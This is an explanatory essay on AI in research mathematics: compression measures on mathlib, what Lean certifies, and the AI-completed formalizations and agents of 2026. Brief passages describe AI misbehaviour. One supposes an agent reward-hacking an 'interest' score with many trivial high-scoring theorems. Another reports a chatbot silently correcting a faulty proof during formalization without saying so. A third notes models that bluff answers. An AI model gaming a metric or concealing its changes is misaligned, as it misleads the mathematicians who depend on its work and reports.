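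This rough count still allows a little improvement as strings get longer. The paper rules this out with a finer count, which uses the fact that the lengths of the pieces must add up to the length of the string. If the number of names of each length grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, the reach is at most a constant times s. For instance, with two letters and one name of each length, the paper's inequality implies that s pieces never cover all strings of length 9s. Doing better requires naming a large share of all strings. The paper's construction picks the strings to name at random and would need more than 10²⁹ names for strings of length 100 alone.

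Aksenov and colleagues point out that some models in which order matters still behave like the number model, as long as the number of expressions grows only as a power of their length. Their thesis is therefore about growth rather than order. They hold that human mathematics grows slowly, like the numbers, inside a body of valid deductions that grows exponentially, like the strings.

### The test on mathlib

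To test the thesis, Aksenov and colleagues used mathlib, the shared Lean library, as a stand-in for human mathematics. They took the version of 17 October 2025 and drew a graph of which entries refer to which. It had 463,719 elements, including the basic terms of Lean from which everything else is built up. For the entries they measured three quantities:

- Depth is the longest chain of references from the entry down to basic terms.
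- Written length is the number of words and symbols in the Lean source.
- Unfolded length is the number of basic terms that remain after one replaces every name by what it stands for, again and again, until no names are left.

The depth goes up to about 300. Unfolded length roughly doubles with each level, while written length hardly changes, with a median between about 50 and 120 at most depths. The largest entry, a theorem of algebraic geometry about maps between schemes, unfolds to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a person can read the Lean version.

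The powers of ten behave in the same way. Each is ten copies of the one before, so its written length is ten at every depth while its unfolded length grows tenfold each time. Aksenov and colleagues argue that in the string model, names from a sparse set would almost never appear inside one another, so depth would stop at one. They conclude that the data fit the number model and rule out the versions of the string model they studied.

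The data are good evidence that mathematics is deeply nested, but much weaker evidence about how fast human mathematics grows. The argument against the string model depends on its names being scattered more or less at random, but people choose names so that they nest. If someone names "abab", then names "abababab" as two copies of it, and continues like this, the unfolded length doubles at every level while the written length stays at two, exactly as in the number model. Such names reach only a thin set of strings, which is roughly the paper's view of human mathematics. The pattern in mathlib would then come from the nesting and look the same whichever model were right. The expansion function depends on whether a set of names covers everything up to a certain length, and nobody has measured that for mathlib.

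One of the paper's comparisons does not fit the powers of ten very well either. If every entry were a name of that kind, written length would be constant and could not predict unfolded length. In mathlib, entries with longer source text unfold to longer expressions, at about 0.4 bits per word or symbol. The authors suggest that the library mixes true names with ordinary expressions built from them. They have not been able to identify the true names, which they call a deep open problem. When they counted only the definition-like entries as names, they found little compression. Much of the shortening evidently comes from lemmas and theorems, so the word "definitions" in accounts of the thesis has to be read broadly enough to include them.

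Mathlib is also a peculiar sample, with uneven coverage of mathematics. As the authors acknowledge, Lean's type theory and contributors' preferences partly determine its shape. Contributors tend to split long arguments into lemmas, and this habit alone would keep written lengths flat. The test also has no control group. The thesis contrasts human mathematics with the rest of formal mathematics, but mathlib contains only mathematics that people chose to put there. The paper's claims about the rest rely on an argument from theoretical computer science.

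### Statements that resist compression

The argument concerns logical formulas, which here are lists of conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition might be something like "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A formula is unsatisfiable if no assignment meets all the conditions, and a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Aksenov and colleagues write that, for a typical unsatisfiable formula, the shortest proof of unsatisfiability is believed to be exponentially long, because one must essentially check every assignment. No system of definitions could shorten the search. They add that radical compression would contradict P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

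That last step doesn't follow. P ≠ NP is about how quickly a computer can find an answer, whereas the claim is about how short a proof can be, and a short proof might exist even if no quick method could find it. Most computer scientists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proofs of unsatisfiability, but this is a stronger conjecture, NP ≠ coNP. Covering typical formulas as well as the worst ones would require a still stronger conjecture. So far, researchers can prove such results only for restricted systems of reasoning. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026), for example, deals with random formulas in one such system.

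In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a formula with three variables per condition can be satisfied takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero, where n is the number of variables. Whether this also bears on the length of proofs depends on whether the new algorithms are deterministic. A randomized algorithm can miss a solution by chance, so a record of a run that found none would not prove that none exists. According to Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, OpenAI's algorithm is deterministic and counts the assignments that satisfy the formula. If the count is zero, the record of the run, together with a fixed-length proof that the algorithm works, proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. When the number of conditions is proportional to n, the run takes 2^(O(n/√log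 n)) steps, which for large enough n is less than 2^(δn), however small δ is.

The paper's claim is therefore false if taken literally. Typical unsatisfiable formulas do not need proofs of fully exponential length. One general theorem that anyone can reuse shortens their proofs, and this is compression in the paper's own sense. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended the saving to every computation that a nondeterministic Turing machine, the standard model of guessing and checking, can perform.

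But the saving is very small. Dias and Lima calculated that, for formulas with a bounded number of conditions per variable, OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain over trying every assignment until the total number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits, and nobody could write down a formula that large. For algorithms of the kind Anthropic found, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) puts the threshold at at least about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Better algorithms may not save much more. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues consider it still plausible that no algorithm runs in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, a conjecture from 1990.

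Freedman's thesis can still hold after this correction, because it requires only a large difference between human mathematics and the rest. A theorem in mathlib may shrink from 10¹⁰⁴ terms to something a person can read, whereas the October algorithms guarantee no shortening for a typical unsatisfiable formula with a few hundred variables. But the idea that most of formal mathematics resists compression is still a conjecture, with less support than the paper suggests.

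### Formulas for taste and interest

If good mathematics compresses well, an AI agent could measure compression and use it as a guide. Aksenov and colleagues propose two measures for this. Let S and B be the written lengths of an entry's statement and of its proof, and let S* and B* be their unfolded lengths. Then

- taste is T₀ = (S* + B*) / (S + B), and
- interest is I₀ = B / S.

Taste measures how many times shorter the whole entry becomes when it is written using existing names. An agent could track the average taste of the results around it, and a fall would suggest that it was leaving the region where definitions are useful. Interest is high when a short statement has a long proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and has a very long proof, so the authors expect a formalized version to score very high on interest.

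Neither ratio takes account of whether other mathematics depends on the result. The authors therefore borrow from PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages. They combine the two measures, after putting them on comparable scales, into J₀ = βT₀ + (1 − β)I₀, where β is a weight between zero and one. Now imagine a reader who wanders through the library forever. From an entry u, the reader moves to an entry v with probability

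P(v, u) = α · w(u, v)/W(u) + (1 − α) · J₀(v)/Z.

Here w(u, v) is the number of times u refers to v, W(u) is the total number of references in u, and Z is the sum of J₀ over the library. From an entry u, the reader follows one of its references with probability α and otherwise jumps to a random entry, favoring those with high taste and interest. An entry's final score, I₁, is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. An entry can score well through its own taste and interest or because well-visited entries rely on it, so a dull lemma that supports much of number theory would still score well.

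Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a related measure, efficiency, E = m/l, where l is the length of a statement and m is the smallest total length of the statements in any proof of it. A theorem is efficient if quoting it saves a lot of work. They also suspect that important theorems tend to be hubs, from which many deductions lead to other important results, or bottlenecks that connect separate fields, as in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

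Entries that the simple ratios get wrong are easy to find. One in Mathlib is "infinitesimal_zero", the statement that zero is an infinitesimal number. Its written length is 8 and its unfolded length is about 3.6 × 10³¹, so its taste is about 4.5 × 10³⁰. The statement is trivial, but it scores high because the number system it mentions takes an elaborate construction to define. The authors know that the library is full of such special cases and abbreviations, and they warn that taste could bias an agent toward abstraction for its own sake.

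Interest has the opposite weakness, since it rewards long proofs, including those that are long because they are clumsy. The AI solution of Erdős problem 1196 included a needless proof of Mertens's theorem, which would have raised the result's score, and the digested version would have lowered it. Efficiency avoids this problem by using the shortest possible proof. No program can compute that over all possible proofs, so in practice an agent would have to use the shortest proof within some limited collection.

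Aksenov and colleagues give a more radical example, for which they thank the logician Sam Buss. It is the theorem that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. A few symbols can describe an enormous k, so the statement can be very short. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that any proof of it within a sufficiently rich and consistent system must be at least about √k symbols long. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, the proof has something like 10⁵⁰ symbols, and no definitions can shorten it. The theorem's interest is therefore astronomical. But there is one such theorem for every k, and hardly anyone would care about a particular one.

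No library could hold a proof with 10⁵⁰ symbols, but an agent seeking a high score could pick a smaller k and produce many such curiosities. This is the reward hacking that Tao warned of. The wandering reader is meant to help, because nothing else in mathematics refers to these theorems, but it may not help enough. The reader's jumps favor entries with high interest, so an entry with a greatly inflated score would attract most of them unless the rescaling limited that score.

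We don't yet know whether the measures match mathematicians' judgments of interest. Aksenov and colleagues say that a systematic comparison remains to be done, and they publish no ranking of mathlib by I₁ that readers could check against their own judgment. Such a study would not be hard to set up. Researchers could show specialists pairs of theorems from their field, ask which is more interesting, and count how often the formula ranks that theorem higher. For now, "taste" and "interest" are names for two ratios, and the evidence from mathlib concerns nesting, not whether those ratios match what mathematicians find interesting.

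### A formula among the people who choose

The Stanford Daily counted Freedman's keynote among the talks behind the rough consensus, but his proposal is in some tension with the claim that people choose the questions. If an agent used a formula to decide where to explore, the formula would partly determine the choice. Barkeshli and colleagues go further in a list of ten criteria for an AI system that makes discoveries by itself. The system should propose new theorems and definitions, select a few as its discoveries, give reasons for the selection, and come up with a research program. The reported consensus leaves these jobs to people. Barkeshli and colleagues knew of no system that kept making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it ran, but they expected AI to discover mathematics very soon.

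People would still have a good deal of influence, because the scores depend on a library they filled with results they cared about. At first, the formula would mostly extend those earlier choices. New results would also be slow to score well, because no other entry refers to a result on the day it arrives. Tao's objection to scoring papers on the day of publication applies here too. People's influence would shrink, however, if agents added their own discoveries to the library and then consulted the scores again, a loop that Barkeshli and colleagues include among their criteria.

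Compression explains very well why people use place notation, but it doesn't settle which base they should use. The theorem about the number model gives some support to Tao's remark that base ten is useful largely by convention, because every base from two upward yields exponential reach. If only the number of pieces counted, base two would be better, since 999 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 4 + 2 + 1, which is eight pieces instead of the 27 in base ten. But base two needs nine names where base ten needs two. One could argue for either base, and the choice of ten comes from history.

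Freedman and his co-authors, including Barkeshli, accept this kind of limit. They distinguish theorems that stand out in the structure of everything provable from those that stand out only within the mathematics people happen to know, and they allow that a theorem may stand out for reasons that are social or otherwise peculiar to humans. They compare the history of mathematics to evolution, in which natural laws constrain the outcome but chance events decide much of it. On this view, a formula could capture at most part of what makes a question matter. Saying that people choose the questions would then be too simple, though not exactly wrong.

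Freedman was also more relaxed than Tao about proofs that nobody understands. Tao would count a verified certificate that nobody understands as two-thirds of a proof. At the symposium, Freedman said that AI might deliver such certificates for problems that mathematicians care about but do not understand, and called this prospect "one of the most fascinating and exciting events" and "kind of like space aliens landing".

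In a footnote, Aksenov and colleagues suppose that the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, has a proof, but that the shortest one is 10¹⁰⁰ lines long. They ask whether that proof would belong to human mathematics and are glad not to have to decide. Because the statement is short and the proof immense, its interest score would be extremely high. But if the proof could not be compressed, its written length would be close to its unfolded length, and its taste score would be near the minimum of about one. The combined score would then depend on β, the weight between the two measures, which somebody has to choose.

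## Machine-checked proofs and what people still have to check

Freedman and his co-authors used mathlib as data about mathematics. Four other speakers at the symposium, Leonardo de Moura, Kevin Buzzard, Clark Barrett and Maryna Viazovska, have helped to write formal mathematics or the tools for it. De Moura put their position most directly when he said that a machine can certify every step of a proof, but people must make sure that the statement and its definitions express what the author meant. The Stanford Daily quotes him as saying that this check is "still going to be a human activity". Buzzard added that the existing libraries lack so many definitions that AI systems will have to write new ones and may get them wrong.

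### What Lean certifies

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. Tactics build the proof as one long expression, and the kernel checks it piece by piece against the axioms and definitions. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, call this design a natural fit for AI because the kernel can check proofs from any source. But the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so a proof can pass even when that statement is not what the author meant.

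In de Moura's example, n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Suppose someone types "for every" instead of "for some". No number meets the new definition, because k = 0 would require n to be 1 and k = 1 would require it to be 3. Lean will still accept a proof that the square of an odd number is odd, since any claim about all odd numbers is true when there are none. It will also accept a proof that every odd number is even. Both proofs are valid, but neither applies to numbers such as 3 or 5. The user could expose the mistake by trying to prove that 3 is odd, because Lean would reject any attempt.

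Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives an example of a mistake that makes a statement false instead of empty. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but its kernel will never accept a proof of it. Such a mistake tends to come to light when someone tries to prove the statement. People most need to look for mistakes that make a statement too weak, because trying to prove the statement does not tend to reveal them.

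Readers must also check what a proof assumes. Lean lets users mark a gap with the word "sorry" and add their own axioms, and a command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why this list matters. The security company found that Lean's logical definition and its compiled code disagreed about extracting one byte from a text at an extremely distant position. The definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. This contradiction could be used to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Readers could detect the trick from the list of axioms, which included an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

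The kernel did not cause the problem that time, although it has had a soundness bug of its own, a fault that could let a false proof through. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so users can check a proof with more than one. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Machines can run all of these checks, so kernel bugs are much less of a worry than the definitions.

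### The eight-dimensional theorem

Viazovska's theorem is a good test of all this because its statement needs several definitions and its proof needs many more. It concerns the largest share of space that equal, non-overlapping spheres can fill. Johannes Kepler guessed the answer for three dimensions in 1611, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1998 with heavy use of computers. In eight dimensions, the spheres fill the most space when they are centered on the points of the E8 lattice. A point belongs to E8 if its eight coordinates are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers, and their sum is even.

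The nearest points of E8 are √2 apart, so the spheres have radius √2/2. An eight-dimensional ball of radius r has volume π⁴r⁸/24, and r⁸ is 1/16 here. Since E8 has one point per unit of volume, the spheres fill π⁴/24 × 1/16 = π⁴/384 of space, or about 25.4 percent. Viazovska proved in 2016 that no arrangement fills more.

To rule out all the others, she used a bound that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had published in 2003. It concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Suppose f is smooth, fades quickly at large distances and is not zero everywhere. Suppose also that

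- f(x) ≤ 0 for every point x at distance 1 or more from the origin, and
- f̂(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

Then no packing has a density above f(0)/f̂(0) times the volume of a ball of radius 1/2.

The reason is easiest to see when the centers form a lattice whose nearest points are at distance 1. Let V be the volume of space per lattice point. By the Poisson summation formula, the sum of f over the lattice equals 1/V times the sum of f̂ over a related lattice. The first sum is at most f(0), because all its other terms are zero or negative. Every term of the second sum is zero or positive, so the right side is at least f̂(0)/V. Hence 1/V is at most f(0)/f̂(0), and multiplying by the volume of one sphere gives the bound.

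Any suitable f gives an upper limit, but most of these limits are too high. In eight dimensions the limit equals π⁴/384 only if f(0)/f̂(0) is exactly 16. Every inequality in the argument above must then be an equality, so f must be zero at every point of the rescaled E8 lattice except the origin, and so must f̂ on the related lattice. Viazovska found such a function, which mathematicians call "magic". She built it from two pieces, one that the Fourier transform leaves unchanged and one whose sign it reverses. Away from the origin, both contain the factor sin²(π‖x‖²/2), where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. This factor is zero whenever ‖x‖² is an even number, as it is for every point of E8. The rest of each piece comes from modular forms, highly symmetric functions that number theorists study.

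*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the Lean version of the theorem, which states that the highest density of any packing in eight dimensions equals the density of the E8 packing. A packing consists of a set of centers and a positive separation s. Any two centers are at least s apart, and each sphere has radius s/2.

Suppose the team had forgotten to halve s. The spheres around the E8 points would overlap and cover all of space, which gives a density of 1. No density can exceed 1, so the Lean theorem would still be true. Its proof would be easy and would not need a magic function, and the kernel would accept it. Anyone who then tried to prove that the density is π⁴/384 would find the mistake. The team did halve s. People had written these definitions before an AI system finished the proof.

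### Two years of work and five days

Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student at EPFL, launched the project with Viazovska in March 2024. They and several colleagues wrote a blueprint, a detailed proof in ordinary mathematical language, divided into small steps for people to translate into Lean. In mid-2025 they opened the project to volunteers, who could reserve a step on its website.

Much of the work went into adding material that mathlib lacked. The two pieces of the magic function are integrals along paths in the complex plane. On paper the choice of path hardly matters, because a standard theorem lets mathematicians deform it. Mathlib contained that theorem only for rectangles, so the team built its paths from horizontal and vertical lines. They also constructed missing modular forms and wrote a new tactic for arithmetic with complex numbers. By early 2026 they had about 20,000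 lines of Lean but still no formal proof that the Fourier transform acts on the two pieces as it should. That step needs paths that touch the real line, where the functions involved are not defined.

Gauss, an autoformalization system from the company Math, Inc., completed the proof in five days in February 2026, working from the blueprint and the existing code. The project grew to about 80,000 lines. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, the team had expected to need another six months.

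A later pass cut the code to 60,000 lines, which Hariharan and colleagues report was harder than generating the proof. Gauss had introduced many small definitions without the supporting lemmas others would need to use them. It also repeated the same patterns where a person would have written one general lemma. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, which makes them slow to compile and hard to maintain. Others proved that 4 = 2 + 2 or re-proved special cases of results already in mathlib. Tao would accept such tangled code only for "merely true" formalization. Gauss also proved a general theorem about modular forms that was planned in the blueprint but not strictly needed for the packing result. The team was still working out how closely the rest of Gauss's proof followed the intended one.

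Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional theorem, where the sphere centers in the densest packing form the Leech lattice. It had no blueprint this time, but it could draw on earlier work because the proof in 24 dimensions builds on the one in eight. In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. says the company gave Gauss only the published paper, which Gauss turned into about 120,000 lines of Lean. According to Math, Inc.'s announcement, Gauss searched the literature by itself and took two weeks. EPFL gives more than 200,000 lines for the 24-dimensional case, but that is probably the total for both dimensions, since Math, Inc. reports that the whole project grew from 70,000 lines to about 200,000.

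### The dispute over credit

Some of the people whose project Gauss had finished were not pleased. "AI is disruptive," Hariharan told Scientific American. Math, Inc. had shared some smaller proofs with them in the autumn of 2025, but then, Hariharan said, communication stopped. His team didn't know whether the company was still working on the problem. They had set aside part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis, and Gauss completed that part first.

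In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) explains why the finish troubled people who had welcomed AI into the project. Avigad, who directs an institute that promotes computer reasoning in mathematics, argues that the formal proof by itself is "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The participants wanted to revisit the argument, understand it better and build libraries for later work. If the company declared the project done, nobody would have much reason to turn the code into something usable, which is Tao's incentive gap. Avigad also thought it would be unfair to present the result as a success for AI alone, because people mostly at the start of their careers had spent nearly two years on planning and groundwork. He calls the episode "drive-by proving", a phrase borrowed from Matt Ballard.

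Math, Inc. cooperated after the team and the wider Lean community objected. It credited the team's blueprint and code in its announcement and promised to help maintain what Gauss had written. Poiroux, a co-author of the team's paper, gave a partly apologetic account. He said the company was too small to improve its system and help the project at the same time, so it concentrated on the system. It then tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test, and the complete formalization came as a surprise. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he told Scientific American. But the announcement describes completing the rest of the project as a goal the company had set after November. The speed of the result may well have surprised everyone, but the company could have told its partners about that goal.

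Avigad's harsh verdict on the bare certificate makes sense for a theorem that experts had already accepted, but it would not for a new proof that no expert has checked, because mathematicians still lack certainty about it. His other point applies more widely. Once a company can finish a formalization in days, the people who started it to learn need some agreement with the company about who does what. In March, Avigad was cautiously optimistic that the two sides had reached one.

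### Definitions that nobody has written yet

People supplied the definitions in the sphere packing project, but Buzzard worried about the large parts of mathematics where nobody has done so. He had explained this worry three weeks before the symposium, in a talk about his own project, a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) grants that autoformalization had arrived. In March, a team at Meta had used 13,000 AI agents to formalize a 700-page textbook in a week, at a cost of about $100,000. A full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages, so formalizing it would take about a month if the same method worked.

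Buzzard replied that companies choose their targets carefully. The textbook covered algebraic combinatorics, where most definitions take a line or two of Lean. The prime number theorem is about whole numbers, and the 24-dimensional packing theorem needs little more than a list of 24 vectors for the Leech lattice. In every success so far, each definition was either already in mathlib or easy to write. Fermat's Last Theorem is also easy to state, but its proof uses automorphic forms, Shimura varieties and other objects that mathlib lacked. Defining such objects correctly can be very hard. Mathlib's definition of a Riemannian manifold, a curved space on which one can measure lengths, took contributors many months of thought, experiment and review.

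Buzzard asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms, which his proof needs. The first attempt was wrong, the second was less wrong and the third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself. One expert's trial of one definition is thin evidence, but Math, Inc., the company with the most reason to disagree, described the same obstacle. Poiroux said that Lean lacked the building blocks for many areas and that the company could not yet formalize proofs there. In April, Buzzard concluded that he saw no path to a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2029.

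Barrett is working on a similar gap in computer science. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a library meant to do for that field what mathlib does for mathematics. One part collects algorithms, data structures and models of computation, with proofs about them. The other is built around Boole, a language into which programmers could translate ordinary code to prove that it meets its specification. Such proofs have taken a lot of work, with those for the core of the seL4 operating system requiring more than 20 person-years. CSLib also has a version of the problem with definitions. One of its theorems states that merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most roughly n log₂ n comparisons for n items. Lean counts the comparisons by adding up marks that a programmer places in the code by hand. If the programmer forgot to place one, the count would be zero and Lean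 would still accept the theorem. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that users could get these marks wrong and plan stricter methods. They give AI tools only an advisory role, and people review everything that enters the library.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, five months later

Buzzard's forecast failed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running the company's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher gave occasional instructions, such as which result to work on next. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after the researchers gave them a platform that records which statements depend on which, much as a blueprint written by people does.

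The agents also wrote the definitions they needed. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and noted that the code develops several advanced theories, including part of the work by Barry Mazur that he had set as a challenge in April. Like the sphere packing team, he had never doubted the theorem. He wanted to formalize the mathematics behind it in Lean and let people explore the proof. A company had again reached the main result first, but this time by a different route from the one he was formalizing.

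The proof shows that AI can now write difficult definitions well enough to complete a long argument, though some of those definitions could still be wrong. If Claude had misdefined an object inside the proof and the kernel had still accepted it, Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true, because its statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of the theorem matches mathlib's, and the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Buzzard then had to compile the code, using a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him after his own ran out of memory. Mistakes in the inner definitions would matter to people who wanted to reuse them, but Buzzard told Anthropic that such code is now robust enough to build upon.

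Checking a formal statement can be very quick if it uses only familiar concepts. In July a colleague sent Buzzard 12 pages of AI-generated prose that purportedly answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's with a counterexample. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for Lean code, which arrived within hours. In under five minutes he confirmed that the statement used only concepts from mathlib, that it expressed the intended claim and that the proof compiled. His account appears in extracts posted by skybrian, in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November, is an extreme case. The Lean code runs to about 17 million lines, but the hypothesis is a short statement about a function that mathlib already defines. The day after the announcement, the nonprofit that develops Lean declared full confidence in the proof.

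Other statements are much harder to read. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, whose statement alone rests on more than 10,000 lines of code outside mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that Tao had used in May as a hypothetical example. Reading its statement means going through about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of most of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit into no general family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. He wrote that the success of Axiom's system in proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that it is right.

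The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the statement would be false and the proof would have failed, so the checked proof is good evidence against that kind of mistake. But if a definition were loose enough to include groups it shouldn't, the list would be too broad and the theorem weaker than the real one, and the kernel would accept the proof anyway. Someone still has to read the 5,600 lines, or at least prove enough about each group to show that it is the intended one.

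The amount of such reading grew quickly in late 2026. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that Axiom's agents had turned the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of some 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Algebraic geometry had been one of the largest gaps in formal mathematics. People use a reference work for its definitions as much as for its theorems, so every definition has to be faithful, including those an isolated theorem wouldn't need. Together with the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, the total is some 46 million lines, about twenty times the size of mathlib, whose contributors reviewed their work by hand over nine years.

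Buzzard's claim that AI could not write the hard definitions was therefore out of date within five months. The warning that people must check definitions still holds, and is more urgent now that AI systems write them far faster than anyone reads them.

### When the paper and the code disagree

Even when the formal statement is correct, the written proof can be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe giving a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. Lean's check confirmed the theorem but did not reveal the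 error in the user's written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, released in September as a paper with Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the given function. The closest Lean results need m + 5, so they are weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound on the pressure by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks that the code does contain a solution. OpenAI told the Hindustan Times for *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. In that case the theorem still holds, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn how the proof works cannot rely on the Lean certificate for its individual steps. In OpenAI's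 larger release in October, about 38 of 290 Lean files did not state the main theorem of the paper they accompanied.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem. But their result covers every possible ambiguity in every possible text, so it is less discouraging for a mathematician working with a particular paper, who can often ask its author what a sentence means.

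That may be the most practical remedy. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Authors who do this know what they meant, but they have to learn enough Lean to recognize it in the code.

AI can also help find places where a text and its formal version differ. When Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about the Navier–Stokes lemma, it located the missing derivative in under three and a half minutes, although they had told it which lemma worried them and traced the discrepancy through the code themselves. De Moura's prediction that this checking will remain a human activity is therefore already only partly true. But a new definition may have no earlier text to compare it with, and then the people who want to use the concept have to decide what it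 should mean.

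## What the OpenAI and DeepMind researchers showed

The speakers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind talked about how much of the reasoning their systems can already do, and they expected that share to grow. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thought that people might be able to outsource thinking within a few years, and Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expected better algorithms to improve the models further. But Brown's colleague Thang Luong called the news about AI having "conquered math" "not quite precise", according to The Stanford Daily.

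Luong's talk was titled "Towards AI Superhuman Reasoning", but the paper behind its most recent results, from a project he led with two others, is more cautious. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) warn that AI companies have obvious reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, and that mathematicians also get publicity from overstating AI's part in their work. The paper counts failures as well as successes, which few announcements about AI and mathematics did at the time.

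### How Aletheia works

The paper describes Aletheia, which is an agent, a program that calls a language model many times and decides what to do with each answer. It uses Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Feng and colleagues did not rely on a proof assistant because, in their view, formal systems could not yet express the questions of interest in most areas of research. No kernel checks the proofs, so Aletheia has to look for mistakes itself.

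It works in a loop:

1. The generator reads the problem and writes a candidate solution.
2. The verifier reads the candidate and looks for errors.
3. If the verifier finds a small error, the reviser repairs it and the verifier reads the new version. If the error is critical, the generator starts again.
4. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or when the agent reaches a preset limit. In the second case it returns no solution.

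All three parts call the same underlying model. Feng and colleagues found that the verifier could still often detect a flaw the model had missed while writing, provided that it was given suitable instructions and the finished solution without the reasoning behind it. They offer two possible explanations for why the model misses such flaws while writing, but did not establish which is right. Training may encourage a model to guess or bluff when it can't work out the answer. Or a long chain of reasoning toward a wrong answer may act as misleading support for it, so that the model assigns it too high a probability.

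### Olympiad problems and PhD exercises

Aletheia's published scores date from the winter of 2025–26. Human experts graded it at 95.1 percent on a set of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had no internet access and answered 29 of the 30. InfoQ (2026) reports about 91.9 percent for this benchmark. The version of Deep Think that had reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 scored 65.7 percent.

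Not all of that improvement came from the verifier. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports that the January 2026 version of Deep Think reached about 90 percent by itself with enough computing time. Aletheia's advantage was larger on a private Google set of PhD-level exercises, where it scored about 46 percent and Deep Think scored at most about 38 percent.

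Aletheia answered fewer than 60 percent of those exercises, and over 82 percent of its answers were correct. On 100 such exercises, a mathematician would have fewer than 60 answers to check, about ten of them wrong. A system that answered all 100 and got 46 right would leave 54 wrong answers. Feng and colleagues count Aletheia's ability to give up on a problem among its most useful features, because experts have so little time to check answers.

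### The run over 700 Erdős problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, the team ran an earlier version of Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open on Bloom's website. It returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, threw out the obvious failures, and experts then examined the rest.

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| No candidate solution | 488 |
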